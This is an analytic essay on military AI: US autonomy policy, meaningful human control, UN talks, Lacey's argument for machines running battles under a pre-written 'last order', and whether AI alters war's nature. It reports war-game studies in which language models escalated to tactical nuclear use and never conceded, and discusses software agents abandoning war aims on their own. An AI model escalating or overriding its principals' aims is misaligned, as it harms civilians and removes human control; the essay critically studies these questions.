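In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced a strategy for bringing AI into almost everything his department does. According to the accompanying memo, quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, AI will "redefine the character of military affairs over the next decade". The wording fits the conventional distinction between war's character and its nature.

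The strategy's practical demands go further than its theory. The Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy* lists seven "Pace-Setting Projects", including swarms, battle-management agents and a platform that gives staff access to generative AI. In a passage quoted by AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, Hegseth tells units to work out how they would have designed their procedures if today's AI had existed at the time, and then to rebuild them rather than merely add AI to the existing ones. A commander's approval of a target is one step in such a procedure, and units may keep that step, move it earlier or drop it when they redesign the whole.

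People appear in the strategy largely as managers and users. Under the Department of War's memo (2026), each project is to have a single accountable leader, an aggressive timeline and measurable outcomes, with "rapid iteration where failure accelerates learning and improvement". These leaders are accountable for delivering programmes on time, which is different from being accountable for a strike. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the Pentagon's National Defense University, Annett and Giordano interpret the initiative as a reconfiguration of decision-making authority. This is their judgement about where the policy leads, since the strategy does not formally move any targeting decision from a person to a machine.

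The directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered Hegseth to issue an updated version within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also requires AI systems to be "controllable", defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Commanders at every level remain responsible. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, point out that this leaves accountability with the chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

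A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) asked what would happen if the new version shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to use their judgement. He also argued that American forces depend on bases and airspace that other countries let them use, and that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing local people so that the host government would withdraw its permission.

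The 90-day period ended on 3 September 2026. Just Security described the update as pending in late July, and no revised directive is known to have appeared by late November. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, though the department could have finished a new one without publishing it.

The American military has already revised its manual on choosing targets, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026. Senior officers approved the revision in April but did not release it. A new chapter on the future predicts a move from systems "in which a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says that faster warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal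 dilemmas, and calls for ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

This is the clearest American departure from human initiation, the requirement that a person begins each attack. But it is a forecast in a manual and permits nothing new. The directive already allows a weapon to select and attack targets after activation, once the three officials have approved it. The revision changes only the direction in which ordinary targeting is expected to move. When Bloomberg asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The reply describes current practice, so it is compatible with the forecast, but it leaves Pentagon officials to determine which decisions are critical.

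Congress may put part of the policy into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it. If the draft passed unchanged, the phrase would become law without an explanation of what the judgement would consist of, and it would apply for the first time to planning, which the directive barely touches.

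### British, French and NATO texts

America's allies use similar language. In 2018 Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Human-Machine Teaming*, a non-binding concept note that explored how to gain military advantage by combining the strengths of people and machines. The ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, has more authority. It calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can provide this by supervising the weapon as it operates, or people can set its limits beforehand. The republic's drones could qualify in the second way, because they search a strip of coast between midnight and dawn under rules that officers wrote.

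In 2021 France's Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, recommended that the country renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons, which could change their own rules of operation and act without any assessment by the military command. It would allow lethal weapons with some autonomous functions, on conditions that keep the command in charge. The weapons it would ban resemble those described in China's 2022 working paper, and the definition is open to the same objection. The conditions on the weapons it would allow matter more in practice.

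One of the six principles for responsible use in NATO's 2021 AI strategy requires clear human responsibility and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in developing and using AI. The Pentagon had adopted the quoted phrase the year before in its own ethical principles. An alliance needs wording that all its members can sign, and this wording lets each of them decide how close to an attack the responsible person must be. Neither the NATO strategy, the Pentagon principles nor the American directive requires a person to approve every target. All three allow human-machine teaming in which people contribute early, by choosing the weapon and setting limits.

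### The case for meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. Its members used "meaningful" to separate real control from a formality, so that an official who pressed a button because a computer recommended it would not automatically meet the standard. The American qualifier, "appropriate", lets the United States vary the amount of human judgement.

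The legal argument starts from an attacker's duties under the law of war. According to A News, an attacker must not only identify a target but also distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, and they depend on circumstances that change. The street behind the fish market may be empty at four in the morning and full at six. Someone who fires a missile at the truck can look at the street first, but someone who launches a drone to strike an unknown launcher at an unknown hour cannot. That person can judge the attack only if the drone behaves predictably and operates for a short time in a small area. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war and helps victims of war, bases its warnings on the difficulty of predicting and limiting the effects of such weapons.

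Three requirements follow from the argument. The person must know what will make the weapon fire, and who and what is likely to be in the area while it is active. She must be able to set its limits, watch it and stop it. She also needs enough time to take in the information and act on it. The need for time is the easiest to overlook under the American phrase, because an officer who approves a target every few seconds has formally exercised her judgement each time.

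The Red Cross does not want to ban every autonomous weapon. It asks states to prohibit two groups, those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. In a position paper of 2021 it described the restrictions:

- the weapon should attack only things that are military by their nature, such as tanks or missile launchers;
- its users should limit how long it operates, over what area and how many times it can strike;
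- they should use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- a person should supervise it and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, proposes nearly the same rules. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restrict the others. The UN human rights office adds that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could get hold of them.

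The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people has a legal basis and a moral one. Legally, an attacker must spare a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and a sensor may not recognise either. Better sensors would weaken this objection, but even perfect ones would not answer the moral objection that a machine should not decide that a human being will die. The moral objection would also rule out some attacks that the Red Cross would allow within limits, such as an autonomous weapon destroying a launcher and killing its crew. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a launcher looks the same whatever its crew intends, while a person's status can change in seconds.

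American officials reply that the law of war already applies to every weapon and that autonomy can make attacks more accurate. A missile that adjusts its own course may spare a neighbouring house that an operator steering it manually might hit. They have also objected that requiring "control" confuses the aim with one way of achieving it. This is a good answer for a homing missile that flies for a few seconds, but a weaker one for a drone that searches for hours, because the judgement its commander made at launch becomes less relevant over time.

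### The UN talks after November 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026.

Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. About 100 states soon supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, and it failed. According to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), diplomats blamed Russian procedural objections for the cancellation of some formal meetings, and delegates spent much of the last night arguing over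 a few words.

Under the two-year compromise, a group of government experts will draft the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The group had already reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, again without deciding its legal status. A 2025 draft of its text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control", and keeps the flexible adjective "context-appropriate", which may be why states with opposed views could work on it. A rule in those words would not settle whether the republic's drones comply.

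The convention in Geneva works by consensus, so states voted in New York instead, in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and can decide by majority. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution there calling for the negotiation of an instrument, according to the Red Cross statement reported by A News. In December 2024, the full Assembly had adopted a resolution on the same subject by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. These majorities show broad support for some kind of rules, but the resolutions are not binding, and the states that build the most advanced weapons are over-represented among the doubters.

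Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026. She insisted that one was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that favours new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

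Some observers and former officers now argue that states should prepare to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did so in 1997 and 2008, after consensus talks had stalled. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty, so neither binds them. A treaty on autonomous weapons made this way could set a clear standard without binding the states with the largest arsenals.

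### The republic's strike under both standards

The simplest version of the strike meets both standards. An officer studies the images of the truck, concludes that it is a launcher, estimates the danger to the market and fires a homing missile that she can divert. She has exercised judgement under the American directive and has control in the Red Cross's sense. The standards lead to different results when the republic sends drones to search the coast and attack any launcher they find.

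| Decision | American directive | Meaningful human control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Going to war | No rule | No rule |
| 2. Setting the aims | No rule | No rule |
| 3. Writing the rules of engagement | Users must follow the rules that apply | The rules must limit targets, area and duration |
| 4. Proposing a target | The weapon's software may do it | The software may do it if people can predict what it will pick |
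| 5. Approving the target | An officer may approve the patrol as a whole | An officer may do so only if she can foresee the likely targets and surroundings |
| 6. Releasing the weapon | The drone may choose the moment | The drone may choose the moment within strict limits, and never to attack people |
| 7. Calling off the attack | The drone must break off or ask for input if it cannot stay within its limits | A person must be able to stop it |

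Neither standard covers the first two decisions, although these are the most political and the doctrine applies to them most directly. Both standards deal with weapons and assume that a government has already decided to fight and knows why.

The patrol could pass the American review. The drones count as autonomous because launchers are a type of target rather than a specific group, so the three officials would have to approve them. The officials could approve them if tests showed that the drones stay on the strip of coast, stop at dawn and recognise launchers reliably. The Red Cross would object to the location because the strip includes a fishing town, and the Red Cross's restrictions would keep such weapons away from civilians altogether. Moving the patrol to an empty headland would remove that objection, but the drones would still need a link that lets someone stop them.

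The link matters most at decision 7. Suppose that at three in the morning the neighbour offers to reopen the strait. The drones are working as designed and within their limits, so the American requirement to break off does not apply. The Pentagon's ethical principles require the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, but this behaviour is intended, even though it no longer serves a purpose. Under meaningful human control, a person must be able to stop the attack for any reason, including a political one. On this point the humanitarian standard supports Clausewitz's argument better than the American one does, although it was written to protect civilians.

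If the officers also told the drones to attack armed men near a launcher, the positions would differ more. The Red Cross and the campaign would ban such a weapon outright, while the American directive would require the three officials to review it, with no presumption against it.

A person in the loop does not guarantee that a strike meets the humanitarian standard. Suppose the republic uses no autonomous weapons, but its software proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer approves each of them before a crew fires. The Pentagon would not require its senior review, because these weapons are semi-autonomous. With a minute for each target and no way to check the software's reasons, the officer lacks the knowledge and time that the campaigners' test requires for meaningful control. Yet the treaty they seek would probably not cover this case, because it concerns weapons that select targets without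 a person, and here the officer formally selects each one.

### The agreement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording. The United States thus accepted the word "control", which it resists for conventional weapons.

The statement is a political promise without inspections or penalties. Neither government is known to have withdrawn it, but the American rules behind it have changed. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework alongside National Security Memorandum-25 that barred agencies from using AI to remove a person from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the earlier memorandum and its associated guidance.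 Its public text contains no rule on nuclear weapons, but the White House also ordered a classified annex, which may contain one.

Congress has given the principle some legal support. The defence act of December 2024 made it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. NOTUS reports that the Senate's 2026 draft would go further and forbid the military to let AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon.

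The Lima statement is narrower than the rule that Trump rescinded because it covers the decision to launch but not the information that leads to it. If software mistakenly reported an incoming attack and a president had ten minutes to respond, a human would still be making the decision, as the statement requires.

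## The case for letting machines run the fighting, and the replies

Some military writers expect machines to fight so fast that waiting for a person, at any point between finding a target and hitting it, will be a fatal delay. Commanders would have far less time than the ten minutes a president might have to answer a reported missile attack.

### Lacey's last order

James Lacey, a professor at the US Marine Corps War College, put this case bluntly in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He gives his own opinion, not that of the Marine Corps or the Pentagon. He predicts that in wars after 2030 AI will run the decisive early battles entirely, and that any country which keeps people in the loop, or even on it, will lose. His reasoning goes like this:

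1. Companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every mental task at least as well as people and can improve itself without them.
2. Armed forces will use it to direct thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, together with missiles, satellites and cyberattacks. The battle will look different every second.
3. These systems will complete the OODA loop in microseconds, so nobody will be able to follow the battle, let alone direct it.
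4. If one side slows its machines to let a person intervene, the other side's machines will shatter its forces in the meantime.
5. People must therefore give all their directions before the fighting starts.

Those directions take the form of a commander's intent tens of thousands of pages long, which Lacey calls humanity's last order. Layers of software agents then apply it. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones on the first, a tactical agent reassigns some of the remaining 9,000. If the whole swarm is lost, a higher agent sends drones from elsewhere.

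Step 4 makes the argument strong because it is about competition. It requires only that machines be fast enough for their speed to outweigh their mistakes, even if good officers have better judgment. Two governments could both prefer to keep people in the loop and still remove them, each fearing that the other already has. A promise to keep people in the loop would be hard to check, since a drone that waits for approval looks the same as one that doesn't.

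Step 1 is weaker. Lacey takes his dates for the arrival of AGI, between 2026 and 2030, from the heads of AI companies, who have an interest in the answer. He first calls AGI a requirement for his predictions, then says that a delay of decades would make little difference, because the American military has enough exercise and simulation data to train a system expert in war alone. This second argument holds only if the next war resembles those exercises and simulations.

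Lacey would leave one decision to people, whether to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he wants the machines to be ready to defend themselves without authorization if the enemy attacks first, since a president might otherwise lose the decisive battles before making any decision. Software would then have to recognise the enemy's first attack. If it mistook an accident for an attack and hit back, it would start a war without any person having decided to.

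Of the seven decisions in the republic's strike, people would make the first, settle the second and third in advance, and leave the other four to software. But the software might still change the second. Lacey would let agents abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait if losses there were heavy and they saw better opportunities elsewhere. For the republic, reopening its strait is the whole purpose of the war. Unless the officers had thought to forbid it, software could give up the strait to save drones, and that would change the war's aims.

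### The battlefield singularity

Lacey calls the point at which combat outruns human thought a "battlefield singularity". Chinese military writers had the idea a decade earlier. Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, described it in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), citing an article Chen Hanghui published on a Chinese military website in March 2016. That same month, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. The PLA held high-level workshops on the match, and some of its strategists concluded that machines could be integral to wartime decisions.

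AlphaGo's match is poor evidence for an argument about speed, because Go players take turns under the same time limits and AlphaGo won by choosing better moves. The match showed that a machine could outplay a person in a game with fixed rules. That supports consulting machines, but it does not by itself justify acting before a person has decided.

Kania suggested that keeping a person in the loop might at some point become a liability, and that the PLA might be readier than the Americans to remove that person. Its commanders distrusted their subordinates and often bypassed several levels of command to direct units themselves, so machines that obeyed might appeal to them. The Chinese military press has since continued to assert the commander's authority, although the last of Liu's three stages, in which machines act on rules written in advance, comes close to what Chen foresaw.

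In *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (2023), the military theorist Ben Zweibelson describes the same shift as gradual. In his account, people move from being in the loop to being on it, and then "behind" it, trailing machines that have already acted. In the most extreme case they end up "under" the loop, when a superintelligent system makes every important decision for humanity, including those about war. Zweibelson calls his article a thought piece and expects people to dominate battlefield decisions for another decade or two. His timetable is much slower than Lacey's, but he agrees that countries will drive the change because each will assume its competitors are building such weapons despite the moral and legal objections.

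### Speed and volume

The claim that people are too slow can mean that they can't react in time in a single engagement, or that they can't keep up with the volume of work in a campaign. A ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, and adding officers doesn't help because each one still needs time to look at a screen and think. Zweibelson gives hypersonic weapons and swarms as cases in which only an autonomous defence may be quick enough. In a campaign, adding officers does help, because a staff with hundreds of targets to examine can divide them up.

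Lacey uses a figure about volume to support an argument about speed. He writes that Maven made targeting five times faster, that adding Claude, Anthropic's language model, made it ten times faster again, and that this made it possible to plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. He gives no source for the two speed increases. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) gives the same total, as did General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at a briefing reported in Defense One's *Hegseth declares ‘decisive military victory’ in Iran* (2026). But the official total counts targets, and one target may take several strikes.

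That comes to about 342 targets a day. If an officer spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would take 57 hours a day, which eight officers could manage. The opening day, with 1,000 targets, would need more people, and so would the night before the ceasefire, when, according to Defense One, American forces struck 800.

| | Targets | Review at ten minutes each | Officers working eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
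| Average day in Iran | 342 | 57 hours | 8 |
| Last night | 800 | 133 hours | 17 |
| First 24 hours | 1,000 | 167 hours | 21 |
| A war with a million targets a day | 1,000,000 | 167,000 hours | about 21,000 |

The ten-minute review is an assumption, but the conclusion would hold even if reviews took much longer. At an hour per target, an average day would need 43 officers, a small number for a campaign that flew more than 10,000 sorties. Lacey also repeats a report that Israeli commanders using a system called Lavender had 20 seconds per target early in the Gaza war. At that pace, one officer could review the American daily average in under two hours. This would save the work of only about seven colleagues, while removing nearly all the time in which someone might notice a mistake.

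Some targets were harder to review than the averages suggest. Officers can examine a fixed headquarters weeks before the war. But more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", Caine said in remarks reported by LatestLY, meaning that they emerged during the fighting and American forces dealt with them at once. A Pentagon briefing published by Iran Watch gives the example of a new launcher that intelligence reveals when the aircraft is already in the air. There were about 105 such targets a day, requiring 18 hours of review, but they would not have appeared at regular intervals. If 20 launchers drive out of their tunnels in the same ten minutes, the force needs 20 reviewers on duty, or it must let some launchers go or shorten the review.

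The Iran figures therefore show that a rich armed force could have a person look at every target at that rate, with some strain at the peaks. They don't show that American officers had ten minutes for each target, or that ten minutes is long enough to learn who is inside a building. Extra time also helps little if the information is wrong, because an officer could study an outdated file for an hour without learning that a building is full of children. The Associated Press found that outdated intelligence had probably led to the strike on the school in Minab, as PBS News' *Hesgeth says more than 15,000 enemy targets have been hit* recounts.

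The last row of the table is closer to the war Lacey imagines. No staff could review a million targets a day one by one, so people could at best approve whole swarms or areas. His conclusion may hold for that war, but the campaign in Iran doesn't support it.

### Authority given in advance

Defenders of human control can accept that machines must sometimes fire without human approval and still argue that people remain in control, as a commander does after issuing standing orders. Zweibelson describes a defence system that fires at incoming rockets by itself but waits for an operator if something as large as an aircraft enters the airspace. Its owners have decided in advance which mistakes they can risk. A rocket carries nobody and leaves no time to consult an operator, while an aircraft usually allows a little more time and may be full of passengers.

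This kind of delegation works because the task is narrow and the crew knows what will make the system fire. A last order for a whole war is much harder to control. Reading 30,000 pages at two minutes each would take a commander 1,000 hours, about half a working year, and Lacey expects staffs to keep updating the document. He also expects them to write it with AI, which would run thousands of simulations and offer officers the most promising plans. The commander would sign limits that he had not fully read and that machines had helped draft.

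By the end of the first day, the machines in Lacey's scenario have reprogrammed themselves and may fight ten times better than they did that morning. Under the American directive's rule on changed algorithms, their approval could lapse within hours of the fighting starting.

A government could grant authority that expires. The republic's cabinet might let drones hunt launchers for six hours, after which it would have to renew the permission. If it did nothing, the drones would stop without needing a radio signal. An enemy who learned the timetable could hide for six hours, but ministers would have several chances a day to accept an offer on the strait, and no drone would have to pause mid-engagement or wait for approval before firing.

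### Prediction and judgement

Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto and Jon Lindsay of Georgia Tech treat AI as an economic change and reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Lacey's. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, where prediction means using data to fill in something unknown. As Georgia Tech explains their scheme, a decision also needs the data itself, a judgement about which action best fits one's goals and values, and the action. When one thing becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap petrol makes cars more useful. Cheaper prediction therefore raises the value of good data and clear judgement.

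Take the truck behind the fish market. Software gives a probability *p* that it is a launcher. Let *B* be the value of destroying a launcher and *C* the harm of hitting a refrigerated lorry instead. Leaving aside bystanders who would die in either case, a strike is worthwhile only if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

If *p* is 0.8, the republic should fire only if hitting the lorry would be less than four times as bad as destroying a launcher would be good. Better software might raise *p* to 0.95, and the limit would rise to 19 times. But raising *p* doesn't settle *B* and *C*, which depend on what the war is for and how much the republic cares about the people in the town. Software that searches the whole coast every hour will also flag far more lorries than analysts could, and the same question will arise for each one.

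Officers could write *B* and *C* into the commander's intent and let the machines do the calculation. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war*, an earlier version of the argument, accepts that machines may replace people where a problem is well defined and relevant data is plentiful, but considers such cases rare in war. *B* falls almost to nothing when the neighbour offers to reopen the strait, and *C* rises if the lorry belongs to an ally. Even junior personnel will therefore need to understand the politics of a war to guide the machines.

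The two sides are closer on the value of human judgement than they seem. Lacey also thinks officers will need a deeper understanding of war than ever, because they must put all of it into the order beforehand. The two sides disagree about whether officers can make these judgements in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay give good reasons to doubt that such judgements stay sound as a war changes, but their argument does not show that a person must examine every target. Judgements made in advance are good enough for missile defence, where *B* and *C* hardly change.

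Their work also predates the language models that now draft plans and compare options. These models make prediction harder to separate from judgement. A model can suggest a figure for *C* by predicting what people would be likely to write about such deaths, but the cabinet must still decide whether it agrees with the figure.

### Brittleness and deception

The faster side wins only if it attacks the right targets. Lacey concedes that AGI systems may be brittle and collapse when they meet something outside their training data, and he wants a professional force ready to take over. This weakness matters more than he allows, because an enemy would try to cause that collapse. Brookings warns that if AI becomes good at solving a problem, a clever adversary will change the problem.

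Suppose the neighbour learns which shapes and heat patterns the republic's software identifies as a launcher, and puts heated frames on 300 farm trucks. A tired analyst might mistake some of the trucks for launchers, but identical copies of one program would probably mistake all of them for the same reason, and could use up the republic's missiles before anyone noticed. The side that paused to look would then be better off. Step 4 of the argument holds when both sides' machines identify targets equally well, but it can fail when one side's machines act quickly on wrong identifications.

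Speed may also fail to end the war. Lacey writes that war is always a matter of mathematical attrition, yet he admits that the loser of the machine battle may refuse to accept defeat, in which case soldiers must fight on the ground. The war with Iran partly supports this concession. Hegseth declared Iran's defence industry "functionally defeated" on 13 March 2026, but American forces were still striking it more than three weeks later. Defense One points out that Iran could still fire on ships in the Strait of Hormuz when the ceasefire began. Finding thousands of targets quickly had not removed the threat to shipping, and the two governments had to negotiate over it. Brookings anticipates this pattern, in which wars fought with AI drag on with ambiguous results.

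### Language models in war games

Another reply is that machines may escalate a conflict that people would have contained. Researchers have tested this by having language models play national leaders. The games involve decisions that Lacey leaves to people, so they provide little evidence about drones choosing targets. But they are relevant to software that advises a cabinet, and to his higher-level agents, which would decide where and how hard to fight.

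In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set three models against each other in 21 simulated crises between nuclear powers, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both players announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which did not have to match. They had about 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one to represent accidents. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser attack that the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

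GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in about one in six of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. A developer who tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. This is worrying for the argument that machines should be in charge because time is short, although a limit on the number of turns is not the same as having little time to decide.

The experiment has limits. The percentages rest on only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. The briefing also gave one of the two states a risk-tolerant leader. No people played the same games for comparison.

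A larger experiment with a simpler game also suggests that deadlines make war more likely. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) covers 320 games with four models, 80 under each set of conditions. War broke out in 65 per cent of the ordinary games and in all 80 games in which the players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods. A known last round removes the fear of later retaliation, so the models had less reason to hold back. War broke out in only 42.5 per cent of the games in which the models could communicate. Governments would have little time to communicate during a battle fought in microseconds.

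Models look much more cautious when they answer a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models in many variations, asking each question five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the scenarios about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, though the models chose either to threaten or to use them in 8 to 23 per cent. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both this study and Payne's, almost never recommended nuclear use in answer to single questions, yet it used tactical nuclear weapons in most of its games against an opponent. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that single questions can miss escalation that builds up over several moves.

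The answers were also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and on 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and experts might disagree among themselves too. They cite an earlier simulation of a crisis between the United States and China that did include experts, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts'.

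The best evidence on the other side comes from Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They reran an earlier war game in which one model plays all eight nations, choosing among 27 kinds of action over 14 simulated days. Each action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear attack. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. With the temperature left at 1, instructing the model to think about de-escalation before acting reduced the average to 2.76, 57 per cent below the original score, and eliminated nuclear attacks.

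Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that escalation depends partly on instructions, which supports Lacey's argument, since officers could put such instructions in the commander's intent. But they tested one small model, with ten runs for each change. They also did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so the republic's cabinet could not tell from the experiment whether the same instruction would keep the peace or lead the republic to lose the strait.

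## Whether AI could change the nature of war

Lacey would hand the early battles to machines but leave people to decide whether to start a war, so even the war he imagines would have a political purpose. Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, went further in 2017, telling an AI conference that he was starting to believe AI would change the nature of war. If Work was right, there is reason to doubt the doctrine's first premise, that war stays political however people fight it.

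Writers disagree about how much AI would have to change war to alter its nature. Most treat that nature as a fixed list of features, so AI would have to remove one entirely. Echevarria reads Clausewitz as describing a mixture, so a large enough shift in the proportions would change it. Others think of war as something that people do and suffer in person, so replacing soldiers with machines might change its nature.

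Two articles in the same strategy journal set out the main positions. Alloui-Cros (2022) argues in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* that AI changes war's character but not its nature, because war is a matter of human passions and conscience. Compagnoni (2023) replies in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?* that this is probably true of existing AI but may not be true of an AGI that became conscious and far more intelligent than people.

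### What AI would have to remove

Hoffman, a retired Marine officer at the Pentagon's National Defense University, examined passion, chance and reason one at a time in *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, written in the winter of 2017–18. He concluded that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways", but that war's essence as politically directed violence will endure. These claims are compatible if the first means that the balance among passion, chance and reason will change, and the second means that war will still involve all three.

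AI could take the violence out of war only if it let one side impose its will without hurting or threatening anyone. According to Compagnoni, Clausewitz considered two ways of doing this. One was for a general to win by manoeuvre alone, which he thought ineffective. The other, which he called war by algebra, was for the two sides to compare their strengths on paper instead of fighting. He thought this impossible because people at war are too passionate to accept the result of a calculation.

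AI may offer another way, by changing what a population believes before any fighting starts. Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* describes systems that do this with language and forged images. If the neighbour's forgeries persuaded the republic's cabinet to give up the strait, the neighbour would have got its way without fighting. Anyone who holds to the list would call this deception, not war. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls the extreme version "phantasmal war", in which an AGI distorts a society's picture of reality so much that its soldiers never leave their barracks. But his examples also include paralysed infrastructure, and people can die when the power and water fail.

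Passion is hard to remove from war. Machines feel nothing, but the people who send them do, and so do the people they attack. Clausewitz also distinguished hostile feelings from hostile intentions, and war requires only the intentions. Hoffman expects AI both to strengthen and to weaken feelings, since governments and their enemies can use automated messages to inflame a population or calm it down. If robots do the fighting, citizens may also care less about a war, and their government may then find it easier to start one over a minor interest and continue it for years. He argues this without data. If he is right, passion would play a smaller part in the country that sends the robots, though probably not among the people they attack.

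To remove chance from war, machines would have to predict the enemy's choices and their own faults. Hoffman expects less trouble from tired and frightened soldiers, but more from mechanical failures and from software that learns something its commander did not intend. Each side would also try to plant errors in the other's systems. Compagnoni concludes that even an AGI could not know everything about the present and calculate the future from it, because war is non-linear, meaning that small errors in the starting data grow into large errors in the forecast. If errors doubled every hour, sensors a hundred times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by less than seven hours.

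Compagnoni nevertheless thinks that an AGI would face almost no friction compared with people. That comparison matters when only one side has an AGI. If both sides have one, each AGI has to predict an opponent as capable as itself.

War's political purpose is safe as long as people choose the aims, but they could lose control over it. Hoffman asks whether decisions made in microseconds would take civilian leaders out of a conflict, and whether political direction would then be delegated, weakened or gone. He expects it to weaken because leaders will have to give their forces authority in advance. He argues that war will remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code and field the machines. In *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, written in 2019 for the American think tank FPRI, he went further, calling war's nature largely enduring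 but "not immutable" and suggesting that machine reasoning might one day count as a new element in war.

Companies may also gain a say in how states use military AI. In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, after a dispute over which military uses of its models the company would allow. *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) argues that a private firm had in effect vetoed a state's use of a military capability, whereas Clausewitz's formula assumes that a state controls its own means. This is a real loss of control, but a supplier's refusal limits a government much as a shortage of shells does, without changing the war's purpose.

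### Why many writers expect no change

Alloui-Cros sees AI on the battlefield as the latest step in a long history of striking faster and from further away. Landmines already act without a person. He adds that machines that follow fixed rules are easy for an enemy to predict, while more flexible ones make more mistakes. In support, he cites Alan Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. But the remark does not show that a system must get worse at each task as it learns more tasks.

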